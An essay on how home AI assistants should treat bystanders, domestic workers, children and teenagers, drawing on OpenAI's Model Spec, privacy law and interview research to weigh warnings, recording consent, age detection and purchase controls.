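OpenAI's Model Spec, as worded in October 2025, mostly favors limiting what a model does without instructions. A model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions, and it may not act as an enforcer of laws or morality. It should consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting the Spec, but it must never act directly on that aim unless told to. So Tom's interests can affect how the assistant carries out an instruction, but not whether it does. If Ana says "vacuum the kitchen tonight",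 the assistant should do it at nine, while Tom is still up. If she says "start now" when he is asleep, it can remind her of that, but it shouldn't refuse for that reason.

The October 2026 rewrite gives bystanders more protection in some places and less in others. According to Newsroom America, care now includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and minimising harm includes taking account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Neither is limited to users. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and users can now override the rule on side effects. In 2025 that rule included the sentence about non-users. If it still does, Ana can switch off a protection meant for Tom.

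Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI has changed how it explains the purpose of root-level rules, which nobody can override. OpenAI now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on preventing the exposure of private information and breaches of the law. He dislikes the change, though he says most of the key elements are still present. It may mean that Tom's privacy is better protected than his sleep.

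Combining the two views seems best for a home. No user should be able to waive the limits on serious harm to anyone. For smaller things, the assistant can give bystanders' interests modest weight by choosing the gentlest way to do what Ana asked and, if that isn't enough, mentioning Tom once. Ana then decides, since she may know that he sleeps soundly.

### What lawyers owe people without a lawyer

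Lawyers have a similar problem when they deal with someone who has no lawyer. The American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct, which US states have adopted with variations, cover this in Rule 4.3. A lawyer who deals with such a person on a client's behalf may not state or imply that the lawyer is disinterested. If the lawyer knows or ought to know that the person misunderstands the lawyer's role, the lawyer must make reasonable efforts to correct the misunderstanding. If the person's interests might conflict with the client's, the only legal advice the lawyer may give is to find a lawyer.

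The rule forbids the lawyer from exploiting the other person's mistaken trust, but doesn't require the lawyer to help that person get a good deal. This is close to Anthropic's position that Claude should be honest and considerate towards people who aren't its principals without representing their interests.

Suppose Tom is going to rent Ana's spare room. Ana asked the assistant to draft an agreement that favours her, and it includes a deposit of two months' rent. Tom reads the draft and asks the assistant, through the home's smart speaker, whether two months is normal. He probably assumes the assistant is neutral. An assistant that followed the lawyers' rule would tell him that it had helped Ana write the agreement and that he should get advice elsewhere. If Ana wanted to keep the assistant's involvement private, the assistant could have a standing policy of not advising anyone on agreements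 between people in the home, and tell Tom about that policy.

The duty not to seem disinterested applies well to assistants, perhaps better than to lawyers, because people rarely mistake the other side's lawyer for a friend. The ban on advice applies less well. Tom could look up the legal limit on deposits himself, and an assistant that told Ana the limit but not Tom would add to her advantage. It should probably tell him the limit, say whom it has been helping, and decline to advise him on whether to sign.

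The comparison also fails because a lawyer normally can't act for both sides of a deal, while a kitchen assistant works for everyone in the room. Ten minutes after the question about the deposit, Tom may want to know how long to boil an egg. His interests don't conflict with Ana's on that question, so he doesn't need a warning about the assistant's loyalties. The duty should therefore apply to particular requests, when the assistant has helped one person with something that could harm another's interests.

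The bar association's rule on confidentiality, Model Rule 1.6, makes an exception for danger. It allows but doesn't require lawyers to reveal what a client has told them if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. OpenAI asks more of its models in some cases, although Tom's position is unclear from the wording.

### When the bystander is in danger

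OpenAI tells its models to try proactively to prevent imminent real-world harm when they identify a dangerous situation. The 2025 text puts this at root level and doesn't restrict it to users. For live video, it adds that the assistant should interject if the camera shows something that could cause imminent injury or death "to the user". In one example, a user is working beneath scaffolding that looks ready to fall, and the assistant warns them. In another, a user leaves a pan on a lit stove and walks out of view. The assistant should stay silent at first, because a warning would be premature, and speak up when the pan gives off black smoke.

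Suppose Ana is using the camera on her kitchen display to ask which shelf would hold a cake stand. Behind her, Tom climbs onto a chair with a cracked leg. Read narrowly, the sentence about video gives the assistant no reason to speak, because Ana is the user and she is safe. Someone could defend this reading by arguing that OpenAI must have had a reason for writing "to the user", and that specific rules usually take priority over general ones.

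That reading is hard to accept. The general rule already covers Tom, and the sentence about video could just as well illustrate that rule as restrict it. A burning pan endangers everyone in the building, whoever the user is. OpenAI also asks models to consider the purpose of instructions as well as their wording, and it is hard to see what purpose letting Tom fall would serve. The drafters probably pictured one person holding a phone and didn't think about visitors. Still, adding "or anyone else" would remove the doubt.

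The case for a warning doesn't depend on who is at risk either. Suppose an unnecessary interruption loses 1 point and preventing a fall gains 1,000. By the same formula used to decide that the front door should stay locked, warning either Tom or Ana is worthwhile if the chance of a fall is more than 1/1001, or about 0.1%. In practice the threshold has to be higher, because people stop listening if they are warned too often. If the camera picked up twenty moments a day that each carried a 0.1% risk, the assistant would give twenty warnings a day, and on average only one every 50 days would come before an accident. Ana would have switched the assistant off long before then. This is why OpenAI's instruction to wait for a sufficient signal is sensible.

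The warning should also reach the person who needs it. Anyone within earshot can act on "Careful, that chair looks unsteady," and the assistant doesn't need to know Tom's name to say it.

Sometimes a warning would reveal a secret. Suppose Ana has secretly ordered an almond cake for Saturday, and the assistant hears Tom mention his nut allergy while Ben is in the room. The danger is days away, so the assistant can send a message to Ana's phone. If the cake is on the table and Tom is holding a fork, the assistant should tell him aloud that it contains almonds, even if that reveals the secret. OpenAI's rules on imminent harm and on confidentiality were both at root level in 2025, and its instruction for a conflict between root-level rules is to do nothing. Applying that instruction mechanically here would leave Tom without a warning, which would be terrible. A developer can avoid the conflict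 by explicitly permitting the assistant to reveal whatever is needed to prevent an injury.

It is also hard to decide when an assistant should call for help itself. When a user reports a stranger hanging around outside late at night, OpenAI wants the model to advise calling the emergency services, and considers it overstepping for the model to announce that it is contacting the police itself. This makes sense while the user can pick up a phone, but much less sense if Tom has collapsed and nobody else is home. For a product that can place calls, the developer could decide in advance that the assistant should accept a request for an ambulance from anyone, and that it may call if someone has fallen and doesn't answer when it speaks to them. This would cause some false alarms, for example when Tom lies down on the floor to look for an earring.

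If Ana herself is the danger, the model should refuse to help her hurt Tom, but under OpenAI's rules it may not report her on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that the company itself investigates cases with signs of serious real-world harm in more depth, and notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company may also contact others who are well placed to help.

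Leaving this to people protects Ana from a model that takes a joke about strangling Tom literally. But help may then come too late, since a quarrel in a kitchen can turn violent before anyone can read a transcript.

### What to say to a newcomer

Most newcomers are in no danger, and the assistant owes them little more than good manners and honest answers. When Tom first speaks to it, it should answer any harmless request without waiting for Ana to finish. It should also make clear that it is listening. People who own the same device will understand its blue light, but Tom may take it for decoration. The first time someone with an unfamiliar voice speaks to the assistant, one short sentence would be enough, such as "I keep listening for a few seconds after I answer." Repeating it at every request would be annoying.

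This doesn't help a visitor who never speaks to the device. Ana would have to tell him herself.

The assistant shouldn't guess who people are. In the worked example of a household with mostly regular users, about a third of the commands that the device attributed to guests came from enrolled users, so an assistant that told apparent guests "I don't think we've met" would sometimes say it to Ben in his own home. Guessing relationships is worse, because wrongly calling Tom "Ana's husband" might be funny but might also embarrass people.

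Even a correct greeting can reveal too much. If the assistant says "Welcome back, Tom" in front of Ben, Ben may learn for the first time that Tom has been in the house before. The assistant should therefore not reveal that it recognises someone unless that person's request depends on it. It also has no reason to comment on what a voice suggests about someone's sex, accent or health. OpenAI's fairness rule, under which models should ignore irrelevant details about people, supports this approach.

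Tom may ask, "Are you recording me?" A truthful reply has to cover more than the wake word. Ana's settings determine what the company keeps once the audio reaches its servers, and the assistant may not be able to see those settings. "No" would be misleading even if the company deleted the audio at once, because a written transcript might remain.

Until 28 March 2025, some Amazon Echo owners could choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which let the device carry out requests without first sending the audio to Amazon. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* reports that the company withdrew the setting because its generative AI features rely on the processing power of its cloud. Owners can still choose not to save recordings, and Amazon promised to encrypt those requests on the way to its servers and delete them after processing. The email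 announcing the change apparently went only to owners who had the old setting switched on, and not to their guests, whose voices the setting had also protected.

How a company handles recordings on its servers matters to guests too. Popular Science reports that Amazon kept Alexa recordings indefinitely until 2019, and that a Bloomberg report that year described employees who listened to around 1,000 clips per shift to help train the system. Lawyers have also used Alexa recordings as evidence in criminal trials.

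A good reply to Tom would be something like "I heard that, and it went to Amazon's servers. Ana can check whether her account keeps recordings." An assistant can give this answer only if the developer has told the model how the product handles audio. OpenAI's rules generally let a model tell people about its capabilities and the tools it can use. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section to the Spec headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

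### What visitors and domestic workers want

In much of the research on shared devices, researchers ask owners what other people should be allowed to do. The survey by He and colleagues, for example, measured how many people would give a babysitter access to a device, but not what the babysitter would want from the family that owned it.

Marky, Voit and colleagues (2020), in *I don't know how to protect myself*, interviewed 42 young adults about connected devices in homes with visitors. Visitors wanted to know what data the devices collected about them, and to be able to express their privacy needs and act on them. Owners wanted to adjust what their devices showed or said when visitors were present. These wishes fit together well. Ana and Tom, for example, would both rather her calendar didn't appear on the screen in front of him.

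Visitors can at least leave, but a nanny works in the house all day, and her employer owns the camera. Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 childcare workers in the US for *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes*. The workers' feelings about cameras often depended on how employers used the footage and on whether the workers thought a camera would worsen a bad working relationship. The imbalance of power also affected whether they felt able to set any conditions.

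These are small interview studies, so they show the range of what people want but not how common each wish is. Both also predate assistants that hold long conversations, which collect much more speech than a device that only sets timers. But the nannies' situation shows a weakness in the usual advice to ask the owner to turn the device off, because someone who depends on the owner for wages, or a lodger who is behind with the rent, may not dare to ask.

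A control that anyone can use without asking is more useful to such people. A physical mute button is the simplest example. An assistant could also obey "stop listening for an hour" from any voice, since this would inconvenience Ana only slightly and she can start it again by hand. It should confirm to the person who asked that it has stopped, and it shouldn't send Ana an alert every time the nanny wants some privacy on the phone. But it would be reasonable to let only the parents switch off a camera they rely on to check on a baby, as long as the nanny knows where it is and when it records.

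### When the account holder is the source of harm

So far Ana has been a well-meaning host. Some account holders don't mean well, and every protection that depends on them then fails at once. The same person may decide what the device records and benefit when those recordings are used against someone else.

*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer et al., 2018) draws on the accounts of 89 people, including survivors of intimate partner violence and professionals who work with them. It found that abusers often need no technical skill. Many are "UI-bound" adversaries, meaning they use the ordinary buttons and menus of a device or account they can already get into. Better passwords and encryption do little against someone who is logged in legitimately.

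*It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) examines abuse through connected devices. The researchers interviewed 20 people who had experienced such abuse or knew of it secondhand, and collected 39 instances, ranging from surveillance with hidden trackers to harassment through thermostats and light bulbs. The study can't show how common the abuse is, since the researchers looked for people who had encountered it. It does show that abusers can use devices that have no camera or microphone.

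An assistant can't reliably tell from a conversation whether a request is meant to harm someone. If Ana says "Turn the heating down while Ben's at home", she may want to make her partner uncomfortable, or he may get hot easily. Accusing her would be insulting if she meant no harm and possibly dangerous for Ben if she did, because she might blame him. OpenAI's ban on models acting as enforcers makes sense here. Ben's protection has to come mainly from how the product works for everyone, so that he doesn't need the assistant to take his side.

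### Searching the cameras for a person

Google's assistant raises these questions in practice because it can search recordings of the home. To use this feature, a household needs the Advanced plan of Google Home Premium and at least one Nest camera that generates descriptions of its footage. People can then ask aloud what happened that day or when the dog went out. The assistant answers with a spoken summary, and a smart display can also show the clips.

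In May 2026 Google made it easier to ask Google Home about particular people. Android Authority's *Google Home is getting faster, better with context, and easier to complain* (2026) gives Google's example. Someone saves "our nanny's name is Alice" in Ask Home and later asks when the nanny came home. Gemini may then use the saved name to search the camera history for a familiar face tagged as Alice. The same update lets people ask for a "Home Brief", a recap of what happened while they were out.

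Alice takes no part in any of these steps. Her employer tags her face, saves her name and asks the question, and nothing in the description suggests that Alice finds out. The cameras were there before the update, so her employer could always have looked up when she arrived. But if Alice works 250 days a year, finding all 500 of her arrivals and departures in the footage would take more than eight hours at one minute each, and few parents would bother. Asking the speaker at dinner takes a few seconds, so the employer may start checking every day.

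There are good reasons to ask. A parent who hears nothing from the nanny may want to know whether she and the children got home safely. The record could also help Alice if she and her employer disagree about how many hours she worked.

But Alice may not be able to use the search. If the family limits it to matched voices, she can't look up her own hours unless they have enrolled hers. If they open it to guests, she can look up her hours, but so can Tom, who can also find out when Ben got home last night. It would be better for Alice and Ben if people the system recognises could look up their own records but no one else's.

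The feature would work the same way on a partner. Ana could tag Ben's face and ask the assistant when he came home. Asking once, because dinner is getting cold, is ordinary. If she asks every night for a month and questions him about each delay, it is surveillance, although each request is identical to the first. A rule applied to each request separately would treat both cases the same. The assistant could count the requests, but someone caring for a parent with dementia who wanders off would also ask often.

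Telling Ben would do more. If the system let every adult in the home see who had searched for them and when, people with ordinary reasons for searching would have little to fear, and Ben would at least know about the searches. Google could also require adults to agree before anyone tags their faces, though Alice may feel she can't refuse.

A shared history can also put people at risk. If Ben looks up how to delete his face from the system or asks the assistant for a helpline number, Ana shouldn't be able to see it in the household's history. So the log should show people the searches made about them, without showing the account holder everything that others do to protect themselves. A shared speaker may still be the wrong place to ask, and the assistant could suggest that Ben use a device only he can unlock.

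### Consent and the law

US federal law generally allows a conversation to be recorded if one party agrees. About a dozen states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require every party to agree, at least when the conversation is private. Suppose Ana has agreed to the speaker's terms, but Tom and his friend haven't agreed to anything.

| Who is talking when the device records | One-party rule | All-party rule |
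|---|---|---|
| Ana, to Tom | Ana's consent is enough | Tom must consent too |
| Tom, to his friend, with Ana out of the room | Nobody has consented | Nobody has consented |

Ana's ownership of the speaker doesn't help in the second case, because she isn't part of the conversation. A company could still argue that a false wake is an accident, since these laws generally cover intentional recording. It could also argue that nobody expects privacy beside a speaker with its light on, but that argument is weak if Tom didn't know what the light meant.

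Courts have had few chances to decide this question, partly because the biggest cases ended in settlements. Apple agreed to pay $95 million over claims that Siri had recorded private conversations after waking by accident. Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million over similar claims about Google Assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing. Apple's settlement paid up to $20 per device to people who had owned or bought a device with Siri, so a visitor who had never owned one could have been recorded at a friend's house and received nothing.

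Recognising a voice raises a separate issue in Illinois, where the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers voiceprints. Before a company collects one, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method and confirmed that an electronic signature is enough for the release.

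Enrolled users can sign a release when they set up the feature. But the device usually has to analyse Tom's voice too, because it can rule out Ana and Ben only by comparing his voice with theirs. If the resulting list of numbers counts as a voiceprint, the company has collected it without his release. The company could reply that the numbers don't identify anybody, because it discards them within a second and never links them to a name. That argument is reasonable if the device really does discard them, but weak if it keeps them to recognise Tom as "speaker 3" in case he comes back.

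European regulators have dealt with bystanders more directly. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, adopted guidelines on voice assistants. The guidelines aren't binding in themselves but explain how the authorities read the law. The board distinguishes registered users, unregistered users who choose to speak to the device, and accidental users who didn't intend it to capture their speech. An accidental activation doesn't count as consent, so a company that discovers it has processed such speech must delete it or find another legal basis for keeping it. The board also wants devices to signal when they are listening, and recommends that voice models stay on the device. Amazon, by contrast, stores its voice IDs on its servers.

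EU data protection law doesn't apply to people's purely personal or household activities, so Ana would usually have no formal duty to tell Tom about the speaker. The company has duties to him, but it can't reach him before he walks into the kitchen and starts talking about his rent.

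## When the newcomer is a child

Tom can agree to a recording if somebody asks him, but Mia is nine, and under US law only a parent can agree to an online service collecting her voice. Her arrival also affects more ordinary requests. An answer that suits Ana may not suit Mia, and an order that Ana could place just by asking needs an adult's approval when Mia asks for it.

Mia can change what the assistant ought to say without speaking to it. Suppose Ana has asked how the killer in a television drama did it, and Mia comes in for a glass of water halfway through the answer. The person asking is still an adult, so a filter that depends only on who is asking won't help. Google's *Filter Gemini for Home voice assistant responses* describes three settings for sensitive topics such as violence. If Ana has enrolled her voice, they work like this:

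| Setting | Ana asks while Mia listens | Mia asks, enrolled | Mia asks, not enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all responses | Unfiltered | Filtered | Unfiltered |
| Filter responses for guests | Unfiltered | Filtered | Filtered |
| Filter responses for everyone | Filtered | Filtered | Filtered |

Only the last setting covers a child who is listening, and it also filters what Ana hears at midnight. A filter that applied to everyone until Mia's bedtime would suit this household better. Google warns that its filters make mistakes and tells parents to supervise their children. It applies the same filter to every enrolled child under 18, so a 17-year-old gets the same treatment as Mia.

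### The tooth fairy

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec recommends a vague answer when someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, because a parent may be listening with a child. It rejects a reply that says no outright and explains that she is a mythical figure of early childhood.

The model can't tell whether a child is there, so it has to weigh the two possibilities. Let $p$ be the probability that a child is listening, $H$ the harm of spoiling the story for that child, and $L$ what an adult alone would lose by getting a vague answer. The vague answer is better when

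$$p > \frac{L}{L+H}$$

An adult who asks this almost certainly knows the truth already, so $L$ is tiny. If $H$ is 20 times as large, the vague answer is better whenever the chance that a child is listening is above 1/21, or about 5%. If someone asks whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, $L$ is large and a plain answer does a listening child no harm, so the assistant should give one.

The vague answer is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule on honesty. It is true, but it leaves out a fact that would change a child's understanding, and OpenAI normally counts that as a lie of omission. A defender could point to another of OpenAI's examples, in which the model invents statistics for a satirical article. OpenAI doesn't consider this lying because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth, and much talk about the tooth fairy is a similar game.

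That defence works for a five-year-old who is enjoying the story, but not for Mia if she has begun to doubt it and asks seriously. The assistant could then say, "That's a good one to ask your mum or dad." This is honest and lets the people who told her the story decide what to say.

### How a system could tell

The most dependable way to recognise a child is for a parent to enrol her, so that the device can match her voice to a profile with her age. In homes with more than six people, Google recommends giving priority to those who need specific controls, such as children. But enrolment doesn't help the device recognise a visiting child, and it is only as reliable as the voice matching.

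Software can also estimate age from the sound of a voice. Children have smaller vocal folds and shorter vocal tracts than adults, which raises the pitch and resonant frequencies of their speech. A six-year-old is easy to tell from a grown man, but an 11-year-old is harder to tell from a woman with a high voice, and a 15-year-old boy may already sound like a man.

A display with a camera could estimate age from faces instead. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six age estimation programs in 2024, the most accurate one on a set of visa photographs had an average error of 3.1 years. That would normally be enough to tell Mia from Ana, but not to tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old, and US privacy law sets its cutoff between those ages.

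What people say is another clue. "My teacher says" suggests a child, but Ben might be reading a story aloud, and an adult who teaches nine-year-olds may ask about the same things Mia does.

OpenAI estimates the ages of ChatGPT users from their accounts and behavior, not their voices. *Our approach to age prediction* lists the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. The topics people discuss can count too. According to The Decoder, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report, the system classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million young people. The system can use months of account activity, while a kitchen speaker may have only one second of an unfamiliar voice.

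How often a device mistakes adults for children depends heavily on the home. Take a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of children and wrongly flags 5% of adults, and apply it to 100 commands from voices the device doesn't recognise:

| Home | Children flagged | Children missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of the commands come from children | 27 | 3 | 3.5 | 11% |
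| 1 of the commands comes from a child | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.95 | 85% |

In the second home, most people the device treats as children are adults. Asking the household whether children live there or often visit would prevent many of these mistakes, and it wouldn't require anyone's voice.

If the device doesn't recognize that a speaker is a child, she may hear something frightening or spend Ana's money. Mistaking an adult for a child does little harm when it only makes a joke milder, but it could do serious harm if a visitor asks about contraception or the right dose of a painkiller and gets a vague reply. The device would also keep making this mistake with the same people, particularly women with high voices. So the assistant should suspect a child more readily when someone wants to buy something than when someone needs health information.

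TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in ChatGPT's teen mode and resented having to prove their age. They can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes these within seven days of verification and OpenAI never receives them. Tom has no account on Ana's speaker to verify, and he is unlikely to send identification to get a cocktail recipe. It would be simpler to let Ana say, "Tom's an adult", as long as the device recognises her voice.

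### Rules for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

- to put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals
- to encourage support from people offline
- to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults
- to be clear about what they can expect.

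The model should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, dangerous activities, disordered eating and romantic roleplay.

The update of 18 August 2026 deals mainly with relationships. With a teenager, the model shouldn't use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. On the same day, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT with these protections. When pupils seem to be taking a shortcut with their homework, this version also steers them towards working through the problem step by step.

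Mia is too young for these rules, so this example takes place in the same kitchen six years later, when she is 15. Ana is talking to ChatGPT on a tablet, and Mia leans over and asks it to solve an algebra problem. ChatGPT would probably respond with guiding questions if Mia were using her own account, but on Ana's it may well give her the answer.

Neither OpenAI's announcements nor its help page covers a minor who joins an adult's session. OpenAI predicts the age of the account holder, not of whoever is speaking, and stops once they have verified that they are an adult. If Ana has verified her age, the system will therefore treat Mia as an adult. If she hasn't, Mia's homework questions could help move Ana's account into the teen version even though Ana is an adult, because the prediction uses both topics and times of use.

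OpenAI says that it will default to the under-18 experience when it isn't confident about someone's age. On a more generous reading, a model could apply the teen principles from the moment someone says "I'm in ninth grade", whoever owns the account. But that passage is about accounts, so a developer shouldn't count on this reading. Adding an instruction such as "if a speaker appears to be under 18, follow the teen rules while they are taking part" would settle the question.

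### Purchases, from the dollhouse to now

In January 2017, American news outlets reported that a six-year-old in Dallas had asked her family's Amazon Echo to play dollhouse with her and get her a dollhouse. Amazon delivered one worth about $170, along with four pounds of cookies. When a television presenter in San Diego repeated the girl's request on air, viewers complained that their own devices had tried to order dollhouses.

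The companies already knew that children could spend their parents' money. In 2014, Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and Google at least $19 million to settle US government complaints about children's purchases inside apps. Amazon fought a similar case, lost in 2016, and then offered refunds on more than $70 million of charges.

All three now have better controls, but most of these depend on knowing that the speaker is a child.

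| | Alexa | Gemini for Home | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child profile | An Amazon Kids profile, with an optional voice ID | The child's Google account and Voice Match | The child's Apple account; a HomePod also needs the child to have an iPhone or iPad to recognise her |
| Parental controls | Time limits, a filter for explicit songs and a record of activity | Google's Family Link and Home apps, plus the answer filter | Screen Time, and a block on explicit music |
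| Purchases by a child with a profile | Blocked in Amazon Kids | Blocked, under the rules for the older Google Assistant | Purchases from Apple's stores can require a parent's approval |
| A child the device doesn't recognise | Can order unless the household restricts purchases | Counts as a guest | Counts as a guest, with music, timers, weather and news |

The entry on Google purchases comes from an older help page, where Google also bars children from using other companies' features that lack a "For families" badge. Google may have changed the rule for Gemini.

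In a home that has never changed Alexa's purchase settings, Mia could still order the costume, much as the dollhouse was ordered. A better default would be to treat an order from an unfamiliar voice as a request. The assistant could put the costume in a basket and send Ana the price, so Mia wouldn't have to hear a refusal from a machine.

Some parents believe that Gemini for Home has made matters worse by treating every child under 13 as a guest. One replied to *A new chapter for Google Home & Nest*, a post by Kattukaran, the head of Google's home product teams. The parent wrote that Gemini turns off Voice Match for minors, so the speaker can't connect a child to the family's music subscription and plays ads, even though the family pays $22.99 a month.

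Google's documentation mostly contradicts this. Parents can add a young child's account and voice to a shared speaker, and Google tells them the child gets access to Gemini once the home has upgraded. The answer filter has a rule for "Voice Matched children under 18", with no lower age limit. The parent's belief probably comes from a help page on the Gemini apps for phones and tablets, where Google rules out Voice Match for children under 13. On the same page, Google says Voice Match still works on speakers and displays "that support Google Assistant", but it's unclear whether that includes upgraded speakers.

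Google doesn't appear to have a policy of treating young children as guests, but the device will treat a child as one whenever it fails to recognise her. The parent may be describing this. The advertisements would still be puzzling, because guests get their music through an enrolled user's service.

### The law on children's voices

The main US law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, or COPPA. It protects children under 13 and applies to online services that are aimed at children or whose operators actually know they are collecting a child's personal information. Operators generally need a parent's verifiable consent before collecting it. Mia's saying "Mum says it's fine" wouldn't count. Ana can consent for Mia, but not for a friend Mia brings home from school.

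In May 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely by default. They also alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete recordings, it sometimes kept the written transcripts. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. The FTC pointed out that children speak differently from adults, so the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand them. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million, delete inactive child profiles, and stop improving its products with data that parents had asked it to delete.

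The FTC has since tightened its rule under COPPA. The amended version took effect in June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. It adds biometric identifiers, including voiceprints, to the list of personal information. Companies may no longer keep children's data indefinitely and must have a written policy on how long they keep it.

The amended rule also has an exception for voice requests. A company may collect a recording of a child without a parent's consent if it uses the recording only to respond to the child's request, doesn't disclose it, and deletes it immediately afterwards. Mia can therefore ask for a song without Ana's consent. But the exception doesn't allow the company to keep a voiceprint to recognise her next time.

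The device protects Mia best when it recognises her, but to do so it has to store the kind of data that the law restricts most. The law can also discourage companies from checking for children, because classifying a voice as a child's may give the maker of a general-purpose speaker the knowledge that triggers the law. If the speaker never checks, its maker can say it didn't know a child was there. In February 2026, the FTC reduced this problem by announcing that it wouldn't take action against general-audience services that collect data solely to check ages, provided that they delete it promptly and meet other conditions.

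Enrolling only the adults would ease the dilemma, because it gives a home much of the protection without storing Mia's voice. The assistant would treat any unrecognised voice as possibly a child's, filtering its answers and refusing purchases. The drawback is that Tom would be treated as a child, as would Ben when he has a cold. That seems acceptable for jokes and shopping. If someone asks about health, the assistant could give the standard safety information whoever is speaking.

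Enrolling Mia is still worthwhile if she wants her own music and reminders, and her parents can consent to that. Keeping her voiceprint on the device would be safest. A company could then argue that it hasn't collected the voiceprint, and there would be no central store of children's voices to steal.

### A teenager's confidences

While Mia is 12, COPPA lets Ana, as her parent, ask to review the personal information a company has collected from her, but that right ends when Mia turns 13. After that, what Ana can see depends on the product. ChatGPT's parental controls don't let parents read a teenager's conversations, but OpenAI does notify parents with linked accounts in some high-risk situations. In August 2026 it added notifications about eating disorders and limited what they reveal.

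A shared speaker usually gives a teenager much less privacy. If Mia, who is 15, asks it about contraception, her mother, Ana, may be able to read the question later on her phone. Ana may think this is right, since she is responsible for Mia and might spot a danger that an assistant would miss. But a teenager who knows her mother can read every question will take the difficult ones, including any about a parent, to another source, quite possibly a worse one.

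OpenAI distinguishes between keeping a confidence and helping to hide a danger. Under its principles, the model should refuse to help conceal harm and, when there is a credible risk, encourage the teenager to involve "parents, guardians and other trusted adults or professionals". Because the list includes adults other than parents, a girl who is afraid of her father can turn to a school nurse instead. The model should encourage her to tell someone, which is different from telling her parents without her knowledge.

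Parents have more authority over the rules of the house than over what a teenager confides. In one of OpenAI's examples, a teenager complains about being grounded for coming home 15 minutes late. OpenAI says the model should sympathise without undermining the parents, and it rejects a reply that suggests sneaking out of the window. By the same reasoning, the assistant shouldn't switch off the front-door camera to let Mia slip out, but it doesn't have to tell her parents that she was angry enough to ask.

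If Ana asks what Mia has been talking about, the assistant can say, as it would about anyone else in the household, that it doesn't discuss one person's questions with another. It should tell Mia in advance about any exceptions, such as a risk to her life, and about any history her parents can read. Sometimes the parent is the newcomer. If Ana walks in while the assistant is answering Mia's question about contraception, the assistant should stop and send the rest of the answer to Mia's phone.
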